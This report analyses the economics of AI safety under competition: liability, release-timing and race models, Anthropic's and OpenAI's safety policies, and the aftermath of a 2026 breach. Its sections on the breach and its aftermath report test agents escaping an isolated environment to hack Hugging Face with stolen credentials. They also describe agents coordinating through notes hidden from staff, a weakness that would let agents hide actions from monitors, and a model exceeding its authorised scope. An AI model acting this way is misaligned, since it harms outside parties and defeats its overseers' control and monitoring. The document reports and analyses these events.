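| Liability | Releases at once if the chance of an unsafe model is below | Never releases if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 400 | 11% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 17% |

Between the two limits, the provider tests the model and releases it if the test finds nothing. The middle row also shows what society would choose. With full liability, the provider would scrap a model with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, even though testing it and releasing it after a clean result would be worthwhile. With a liability of 100, it would release the same model untested.

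In this analysis, releasing a model also reveals whether it is safe. The assumption is that if the model is unsafe, the provider withdraws it and the harm stops. Immediate release therefore has an advantage over a weak test, and the provider never uses a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe models. The assumption suits a chatbot that gives bad advice better than an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

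### Two providers that release too early

Choi and colleagues then add a second provider. A firm that releases a safe model in the first period keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives in the second period. This first-mover advantage could come from user data, from using a better model to build the next one, or from customers' reluctance to switch. Developers also use similar methods, so if one firm's model is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too. Each firm sees only its own test results, but both see what happens after a release.

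Suppose two firms each have a model with a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the correlation between the two risks is 0.5. There is then an 85.5 per cent chance that both models are safe, and each firm has a 4.5 per cent chance of having the only safe model. Suppose also that tests catch every unsafe model, the first mover keeps 70 per cent of the market, and firms that are on the market together share profit and liability. Liability is 400, the level at which a single provider would choose correctly.

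The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods.

| | Rival releases at once | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases at once | 16.9 | 21.7 |
| Firm tests first | 12.1 | 18.9 |

Each firm earns more by releasing immediately, without testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release immediately and earn 16.9 each, although each would have earned 18.9 if both had tested first. Society loses 10 in total because early release exposes it to unsafe models that the tests would have caught. A single provider with the same liability would have tested first.

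A firm that releases alone loses 4 on average in the first period, because it earns 36 in expected profit and pays 40 in expected damages. But it gains 6.8 in the second period from keeping 70 per cent of the market instead of half. It gets this gain only if both models are safe, because otherwise the two firms do not compete in the second period. Shared flaws make it more likely that both models are safe, and so encourage a race.

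Both firms release immediately if the first mover keeps more than about 62 per cent of the market, and both test first if it keeps less than about 56 per cent. In between, each firm prefers to do whatever its rival does, so they might both test or both release. Choi and colleagues attribute an early release in this middle range to the fear of missing out. If its rival releases early, a firm expects to lose less by releasing too, because the two firms then split the expected first-period loss.

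It is unclear how much of the AI market the first mover keeps. Developers' market shares change within months, but few existing customers seem to switch right after a rival's release.

### Two providers that wait for each other

A firm can also learn about its own model from a rival's release. Suppose tests catch only four in five unsafe models and the other numbers stay the same. A clean test lowers the estimated chance that a firm's model is unsafe from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent. That estimate falls to 1.0 per cent if the rival's model has proved safe, but rises to 19.6 per cent if the rival's model has failed, in which case the firm would cancel its release despite the clean test.

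The firm that waits gets this information without bearing the risk of releasing first. If the information is valuable enough, both firms may wait too long. Suppose the two models share every flaw, so they are either both safe or both unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 14 per cent, tests catch 70 per cent of unsafe models, and the first mover keeps 55 per cent of the market.

| | Rival releases at once | Rival tests first |
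|---|---|---|
| Firm releases at once | 6.4 | −2.7 |
| Firm tests first | 15.5 | 2.9 |

Now each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If both wait, they earn 5.8 together, but they would earn 12.8 if at least one released at once. An early release would also leave society better off by 17.4. The tests are too weak to justify the delay, because an unsafe model reaches the market in the second period unless both firms' tests catch the flaw, which has only a 49 per cent chance of happening.

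The harm in this example is 1,000. If it were more than about 1,230, society would be better off if neither firm ever released a model this likely to be unsafe, so the delay would not be too long. Choi and colleagues likewise find that when the possible harm is very large and both periods count about equally, society does best if neither firm releases in the first period. Waiting too long is therefore mainly a concern with moderate harms, such as costly errors in business software.

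In general, rivalry can lead to either a race or too much waiting, depending on the chance that a model is unsafe. If a firm's liability equals one period's profit and the first mover keeps 75 per cent of the market, early release is profitable for every firm when that chance is below 50 per cent. A race is possible between 50 and 60 per cent, and too much waiting is possible between 60 and 73 per cent. Above 73 per cent, firms wait whether or not they have a rival. These percentages are high only because the liability is so low. In the earlier example of a race, where the liability was ten times the profit, a 10 per cent risk was enough for a race.

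### Releasing before the model is finished

The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats the release date as a continuous choice instead of a choice between two periods. In its setup, an AI system becomes better and safer with development time, at a diminishing rate, and the first firm to release gets a larger share of the market.

Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), and harm is the square of the gap between quality and 1. Firms discount future profits at 25 per cent a year. A single firm would release after about 19 months, with quality of 0.80. If there are two firms and the first to release gets 60 per cent of the market, each is willing to release after six months to stop the other from going first. Quality is then 0.41, and the harm is about nine times as large as with a single firm.

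Qi's conclusion that both firms release at the earlier date does not follow from the preprint's profit formula. In the example, only one firm would release early, after six months. The other would earn about 20 per cent more by waiting until month 19 than by releasing at the same time as its rival. It would get a smaller share of the market but sell a much better product.

Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would backfire, because the regulator would freeze a model while reviewing it and firms would submit unfinished models sooner. But the waiting period reduces the profit from every submission date by the same proportion, so in this formula it gives firms no reason to submit sooner. The preprint is marked as preliminary and has not been peer reviewed. Its more reliable finding is that even a modest first-mover advantage can greatly shorten development when a firm considers only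 profit.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A firm may also have to choose between speed and safety long before release, because it has a limited number of engineers and computers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

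In a one-period version of such a race, simplified for illustration, a firm's expected payoff is

(chance that it wins) × (chance that its system is safe) × prize − (chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe) × loss.

If any firm causes a catastrophe, every firm bears the loss. Suppose the prize is 100 and the loss is 400 for each firm. The firms are equal in size, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If a firm spends nothing on speed, its system has an 8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That chance rises by 4 percentage points for each 10 per cent of its resources that the firm moves to speed.

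The table shows the result when no firm could gain by changing its own division of resources.

| Number of firms | Resources spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Value of winning | Value of a rival's win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 16.4% | 18.2 | −65.5 |
| 3 | 27% | 18.8% | 5.9 | −75.3 |
| 4 | 30% | 20.0% | 0 | −80.0 |
| 8 | 34% | 21.7% | −8.5 | −86.8 |

More firms make the race riskier, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. With two firms, each has half the chance of winning and can only take the other half from its rival, while with eight, each can try to take seven-eighths from the others. Each firm therefore gains more from extra speed, relative to the risk that speed adds to its own system.

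In the example, the critical market size is four firms, at which winning has an expected value of zero to a firm. With more than four, the expected value is negative. Eight firms would still race, because a firm's own win is worth −8.5 to it, while a rival's win is worth −86.8. They would all be better off if nobody built the system, but no single firm can bring that about by dropping out.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find such a critical size in their own analysis, in which firms also choose how soon the system is likely to arrive. Below it, giving each firm more resources speeds up development but lowers the risk of catastrophe, plausibly because firms that could win a valuable prize use some of the extra resources to protect it. Above it, more resources raise the risk.

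The analysis also explains how a firm can sincerely warn of a catastrophe while racing towards it. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, reports a further implication, that firms may ask for regulation out of self-interest because common limits would reduce the pressure on each to sacrifice safety.

A firm that limits its spending on speed can also lead its rivals to spend less on it, if they believe the firm will keep to its limit. In the example with two firms, suppose one commits to spending only 15 per cent of its resources on speed. Its rival's best response is to cut its own spending on speed from 21 to 18 per cent. The first firm is then less likely to win, but its expected payoff rises from −23.6 to −19.7, and its rival's rises to −12.4.

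### Why a third rival can reduce risk

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about how the number of firms affects safety. In the model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Development is more dangerous with two firms than with one, but adding more firms can make it safer.

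Let N be the number of firms, and let π be the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Starting from equal restrictions, a firm's incentive to loosen its own is proportional to

(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)).

If the gain from winning is half the loss from a catastrophe, this incentive falls from 0.100 with two firms to 0.083 with four and 0.051 with eight. If the gain is ten times the loss, the incentive rises from 0.417 with two firms to 0.536 with four. The formula implies that two is the worst number of firms only if the gain is smaller than the loss.

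The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how a firm's carelessness causes harm. In Polborn's analysis, every firm uses its technology and the least restricted firm determines the risk, so a firm always raises the risk by becoming less restricted than the others. With more rivals, it gains less by doing so but still faces the full increase in risk. In the hypothetical race to AGI, a firm's carelessness matters only if that firm wins, which is less likely when there are more firms.

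Polborn's assumption fits a danger that many firms could each cause independently, such as AI agents getting out of control, while the race model fits a technology in which the first success settles the outcome. Frontier models have followed one another within months, so it is uncertain whether any first success will be decisive. The claim that more firms mean more risk is therefore less certain than the claim that two rivals take more risk than one firm.

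### Firms that can slow down together

In the analyses so far, each firm chooses without being able to respond to its rival. But a developer can see that a rival has slowed down and decide whether to do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two such firms would hold back without government intervention. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down.

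Each firm can develop its models at any speed from zero to a maximum of 1, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the maximum. As long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle, there is no danger. Once it goes further, a disaster can occur at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Before that, a firm's profit is

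exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's progress. If α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research advances.

In the simplest case, the yearly probability of disaster is the same however far the leader has gone beyond the safe level. The firms race or pace depending on how this probability compares with two cutoffs.

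| Yearly risk of disaster while beyond the safe level | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the risk is below this cutoff, each firm prefers the race. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leading firm gives up when it slows down alone. If the risk is above this cutoff, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger stops until the rival catches up.

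Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.2, g is 0.6 and the firms discount future profits at 40 per cent a year. The cutoffs are then yearly risks of 12 and 20 per cent. If the risk is 15 per cent, pacing is worth about 4.5 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing 4.0 times. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Five years of racing would carry a 53 per cent chance of disaster.

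Even a risk just below the lower cutoff would bring a 45 per cent chance of disaster within five years, yet the firms would still race. In this game, they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about everyone else's losses. Faster safety research would help too. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 6 and 10 per cent.

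Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each advances only as fast as safety research as long as the other does the same, and if either goes faster, both race forever. The threat works only if they can see each other's progress. A developer often uses a new model internally before the public learns of it, and during that time it can build a lead without provoking a response.

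Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it. In the example with a 15 per cent risk, firms can sustain pacing if this delay is at most about two years. If the risk is 13 per cent, the limit is about seven months. When the risk is only slightly above the lower cutoff, pacing is barely better than racing, so even a short secret lead would tempt a firm to cheat.

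The game assumes that both firms know exactly how far they can safely go, which makes restraint look easier. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, so each could sincerely claim to be within the safe limit. The game also has only two firms. A third firm that did not hold back could overtake both, and their restraint would then no longer prevent the danger.

In Qi's preprint, further work makes a model safer, so a rushed model is dangerous because it is unfinished. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that greater capability creates the danger unless safety research keeps up. Extra months before a release therefore improve safety only if the provider uses them to test and repair the model instead of making it more capable.

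### Models of prices and models of a prize

The race models don't address Spence's question. None of them has a marginal buyer who values safety differently from the average buyer, so a Spence distortion cannot arise in them.

| Analysis | What firms choose | What they compete for | Effect of rivalry on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence | Price and quality | Nothing, since there is one firm | Outside the analysis |
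| Tsoy | Safety training and output | Customers, through lower costs | Can raise it above the level that maximises joint profit |
| Choi and colleagues | Release date | Market share | Can bring release forward or delay it |
| Qi | Release date | Market share | Brings release forward |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety | A prize for the first firm | Lowers it |
| Polborn | Restrictions on the technology | A prize, or shares of it | A second firm lowers it, but further firms can raise it |
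| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of development | Profit from being more capable | Leads to racing or joint restraint, depending on the risk |

The analyses by Choi and colleagues and by Qi are closest to an ordinary market, because their firms earn profits from customers. But the firms don't set prices, and their market shares depend on who releases first. Choi and colleagues also leave out spending on safety, so a firm in their analysis can't hire more testers to finish sooner. The race to AGI is even less like selling subscriptions, because it concerns the value of reaching a goal first.

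A merger between two providers could therefore have opposite effects in the two kinds of analysis. It would probably raise prices, which excludes buyers and, as shown earlier, gives a firm less reason to pay for improvements with a one-off cost. But it would also remove one competitor from the race. Combining the two effects would require an analysis in which firms set prices, invest in safety and choose when to release, and none of the analyses here includes all three decisions.

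### Whether safety wins sales or costs time

Some people, including the critic of Dafoe mentioned earlier, expect rivalry to make AI safer because a careful provider can win customers from a careless one. The think tank CNAS (2026) finds that demand for AI safety and security varies between consumers, businesses and governments, so this effect should be stronger in some markets than others.

The race models start from the opposite assumption. *Information Hazards in AI Races* states that competitors must trade off spending on performance, which raises their chance of winning the race, against spending on safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. If so, a firm can't win by being safer. Both sides can therefore reason correctly and still disagree, because one assumes that safety attracts customers and the other assumes that it takes time or resources a firm needs to stay ahead.

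Extending the weekly-access example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose two providers share the market, each with 20,000 customers and a profit of $40 a week per customer. One has a new model ready that will sell for 20 weeks, until its successor arrives. Another week of testing would cost the provider $0.8 million in lost profit. Its profit would also change by about $0.15 million for each 1 per cent of its customers that it gained or lost for the remaining 19 weeks.

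The provider could spend the week checking the model's answers, which buyers would notice. That would save it $0.5 million in damages and win it 3 per cent more customers from its rival. Or it could spend the week testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks, which buyers would not notice. That would save it $1 million in damages, but 2 per cent of its customers would switch to the rival because of the delay.

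| Use of the extra week | Gain if no customers could switch | Gain with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers | −$0.30 million | +$0.16 million |
| Testing for help with cyberattacks | +$0.20 million | −$0.10 million |

If customers could not switch to a rival, the provider would test whether its model helps with cyberattacks and would not check the accuracy of its answers any further. Because they can switch, it does the extra accuracy checks and skips the cyberattack tests. Rivalry has made the product safer for its buyers but more dangerous to everyone else. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that competition improves safety.

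Competition is therefore most likely to reduce failures that buyers can see and that hurt them, such as an agent deleting their files. The race models fit best where a safeguard protects outsiders, takes time and goes unnoticed by customers. Much of the testing of whether a model would help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks is of this kind.

The time each kind of safety work takes, and customers' demand for it, can also change. A provider that can hire more testers, or test a model during training, loses less time to its rivals. Customers would pay for safeguards against break-ins, as noted earlier, if courts held them liable for what their agents do. With either change, rivalry would reward some testing that it now discourages.

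## What the firms have done

Some safety precautions are profitable, so taking one is evidence of a motive other than profit only when it costs more than the firm could expect to get back. Little of what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 and 2026 clearly meets that standard.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

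Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, without that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

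Three of its remaining commitments depend on what rivals do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close to one | To argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
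| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The table does not cover the case where Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. Rivals tend to follow within months, so this case may be the most likely. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that case.

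A profit-maximising firm would choose much the same commitments as Anthropic. Such a firm loses least by delaying when no rival is close enough to take its customers, or when every rival bears similar costs. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it had found affordable. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons at "reasonable costs". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

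However, a firm that cared only about preventing harm might have dropped the pledge too. Suppose a careful provider exposes outsiders to $1 of expected harm per customer and a careless one to $3. If the careful provider withdraws and more than a third of its customers move to the careless one, total harm rises. This argument depends on how many customers would switch, and any provider can believe it is the careful one.

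Anthropic also gave reasons that have little to do with competition. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Even a long laboratory trial of whether models help with biological work gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged were more than any single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

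Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Even if Anthropic had good reasons for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the change makes its future pledges less believable to rivals. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

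### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI put a similar condition in its safety rules in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, on four conditions:

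- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done so.
- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on some scale and a rival's scored 30, the last condition would still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards to 31, so the least careful rival would set the minimum.

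The condition on overall risk gives more protection against some harms than others. When an attacker can get the same help from a rival without safeguards, OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm, so dropping the refusal adds little risk. But damage from accidents adds up across firms. If two firms' agents each do $10 million of damage a year, the total is $20 million. The clause is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for agents that break into other people's computers.

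A profit-maximising firm would want this option, because a safeguard that annoys customers loses it more sales when a rival does without one. A firm that wanted only to reduce harm might also want it, so that it could drop safeguards that no longer prevented harm. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main account of its safeguards in August 2026, when it was making them stricter. This is weak evidence of restraint, since the conditions for using the clause may not have arisen.

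### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), agents escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

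About 700 agents took part in the hack of Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets but did not affect other models, applications or software packages. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. For months beforehand, the agents had left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

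The breach harmed Hugging Face and its customers as owners of computers and data, not as buyers of OpenAI's models. It happened during testing, so it did not depend on the price of access to the models or on how many customers they had. The harm was therefore external, and the gap between marginal and average buyers does not help explain it.

A profit-maximising firm would monitor such tests too little, because it pays for the monitoring while others bear much of the harm. OpenAI's conduct fits this prediction. Before the breach, it monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, not every training run or other use of a model with tools, and it extended its monitoring afterwards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes further and blames an internal culture that "prioritises growth and rapid model development over safety", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face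 hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

OpenAI may instead have underestimated the danger. Suppose extra monitoring costs $20 million and would prevent a breach that does $1 billion of harm. A firm liable for all of the harm would pay for the monitoring if it thought the chance of a breach was at least 2 per cent, while a firm liable for a quarter of the harm would pay only if it thought the chance was at least 8 per cent. A firm that skipped the monitoring might have estimated the chance at 5 per cent and disregarded the harm to outsiders, or it might have wrongly estimated the chance at 1 per cent.

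Both firms would start monitoring after a breach showed the danger was greater than they had thought. So OpenAI's later improvements don't show which explanation is right, but evidence of what its staff believed before the breach could. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, and the case may reveal internal records.

According to SGGP's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If that is right, buyers who wanted to reward the most careful provider could have known about only a third or so of these incidents.

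### The training pauses

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28. Forlini notes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that work on customer products continued.

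OpenAI had a second reason to pause. It had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cybersecurity capability, and its own rules required stronger safeguards before it went further. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation. OpenAI had therefore kept a commitment that had become expensive, whereas Anthropic had removed its pledge in February.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely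 used data compression tool. OpenAI disclosed the flaw to Brotli's developers, which also helped Brotli users with no connection to OpenAI. Training resumed on October 1.

OpenAI described "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. A rough calculation shows the August pause could have been profitable. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion that month. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $150 million in sales. If another breach would cost OpenAI $5 billion in lost customers, damages and new restrictions, the pause would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a breach by about three percentage points. The tenth and the $5 billion are guesses, though not extreme ones.

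Fear of what the models might do could also explain the pauses. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety said work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for ways to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Such coordination would protect the public, but it would also delay OpenAI's rivals along with OpenAI.

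OpenAI slowed down without any promise that its rivals would follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. But on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of racing implies that a firm can benefit from slowing down alone when the danger to the firm itself is high enough.

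In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a new model looks more costly than a short pause, but OpenAI lost only the extra revenue the model would have earned, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra. Customers would also pay less for an agent that exceeds its instructions. Shelving a model that customers wanted, and that endangered only outsiders, would be stronger evidence of concern for others.

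### Lawsuits after the breach

By the end of September, a private lawsuit had asked a court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Members of a Senate subcommittee had also written to OpenAI's chief executive asking for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

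California sued OpenAI on November 16, calling its conduct a public nuisance. The state asks the court to order changes and to make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, less than three minutes of OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion a year. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion. The share of this kind of harm that OpenAI would have to pay for is therefore still almost unknown.

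When California sued OpenAI, at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Associated Press reports. Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains and monitors its models from training to release. Outsiders have only partly checked these safeguards. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

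### Revenue and users after the breach

OpenAI's revenue apparently kept growing. On September 29, Axios reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. That is so far above the August figure of over $40 billion that the two may not measure the same thing.

Even reliable growth figures would not show that buyers were indifferent to the breach, because revenue might have grown faster without it. If revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion, growth to $70 billion would mean the breach had cost OpenAI $5 billion. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and the new model could have attracted more customers than the breach drove away. Businesses with long contracts could not leave immediately. Others may have thought no provider was safer, since Anthropic's agents had also exceeded their limits.

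Customers may also have stayed because the breach did not threaten them. OpenAI said the breach had not affected customer data or commercial services. Customers who cared about Hugging Face's losses could have reasoned that cancelling one subscription would not change OpenAI's conduct.

Comparing users before and after the breach would be more informative. In Zou's survey of June 2026, a month before the breach, 58 per cent of users said ChatGPT was their main assistant. Repeating the survey and asking whether people had heard of the breach would show whether those who had were more likely to switch assistants. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the breach from that of new models.

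### Spending on safety

Public figures cover only part of what the firms spend on safety. Neither OpenAI's August account nor Anthropic's announcement of its new policy gives a total safety budget or the number of people who work on safety.

| Precaution | Reported cost | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring at OpenAI | About 20% of the computing used by the model activity it covers | OpenAI |
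| Computing used to investigate the Hugging Face breach | $4–15 million | Outside experts who spoke to Fortune |
| Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons | "Reasonable costs" | Anthropic |

The 20 per cent figure does not mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of its computing power or budget on safety. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between kinds of work.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI will not bill customers for this monitoring. Under the markup rule, even a firm that only maximises profit would not raise its price to cover the cost of monitoring its research, because this cost does not depend on the number of customers. In the weekly-access example, a fixed cost of any size leaves the most profitable price at $60, provided the firm stays in business. If monitoring instead added $4 to the cost of serving each buyer, the price would rise to $62.

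To tell whether a firm spends less on safety than is socially optimal, one would need to know how much harm its next dollar would prevent. Even a complete safety budget would not show this. Suppose two providers each spend $500 million, and another $1 million would prevent $5 million of harm at the first but only $500,000 at the second. The first spends too little and the second too much. A count of safety staff would have the same weakness. Firms also decide for themselves what to call safety, so a budget could include work on accuracy that customers would have paid for anyway.

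Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents on managing the risks of advanced models in 2025. That count is also a poor measure of safety, because a new or updated document can loosen a commitment, as Anthropic's did in February 2026.

### A firm that also values welfare

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they pursue a social mission as well as profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out how such a firm would set its prices. In their model, a firm has a monopoly over an AI that can do certain people's jobs. It may value profit, the welfare of households and the stability of the labour market. Its price follows a modified markup rule:

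(price − marginal cost) / price = M / elasticity of demand.

If the firm cares only about profit, M is 1. If it also values each dollar of household gain as much as μ dollars of profit, M falls to 1 − μ. M rises if the firm wants to protect poorer workers who compete with the AI. M also rises if the firm wants to avoid cutting anyone's wages, and in that case it can exceed 1.

In the weekly-access example, a firm with μ of one half and no concern about jobs would charge about $46.70 instead of $60 and serve about 53,000 buyers instead of 40,000. Its profit would fall by about $180,000 a week, and buyers would be about $620,000 a week better off.

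Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 US occupations, assuming AI can do each job at half the cost of a worker. They express markups as a percentage of cost, not of price.

| What the firm values | Workers replaced | Markup at first | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Any | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | Any | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, welfare, equality and stable jobs | Low-paid | 33% | 20% |
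| Profit, welfare, equality and stable jobs | High-paid | 15% | 20% |

A firm that wants only profit raises its markup over time, because workers gradually leave the occupation and stop competing with the AI. A firm that also wants to protect low-paid workers charges almost the same price at first, but later lowers its markup. A high price today is therefore weak evidence of either motive.

Concern for the poor changes prices little in these calculations. Cashiers, for example, are among the lowest-paid workers, but their households are on average at the 42nd percentile of income, so protecting their wages helps many people who are not poor. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded firm with market power should mostly refrain from using it, except perhaps in the very short run. They add that market power already limits the use of AI and so protects workers at consumers' expense,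 an argument that resembles Buchanan's about pollution.

The paper covers prices and lost wages and explicitly excludes safety risks. But the firm that charges $46.70 has a third more buyers, so harm that grows with use would rise by a third unless the firm made its model safer. Restrepo discloses that he is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

The same kind of weight applies to safety in the earlier example of weekly testing, where the second week cost the provider $0.6 million and buyers $0.8 million but spared outsiders $3 million of uncompensated harm. A provider that valued a dollar of other people's gain at more than about 27 cents of its own profit would test for the second week. It would never test for a third, because that week is not worth its cost. In this example, a firm could choose the socially optimal amount of testing while caring much more about its own profit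 than about anyone else.

### Public-benefit status and investors

A firm's legal form and its owners affect whether it can act on such aims. Anthropic is a Delaware public-benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm has been one since October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it harder for shareholders to win a lawsuit against directors who shelve a profitable model for safety reasons.

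But the status does more to permit restraint than to require it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance. Someone whose data an AI agent has stolen can sue for damages, but not on the grounds that the directors gave the public purpose too little weight.

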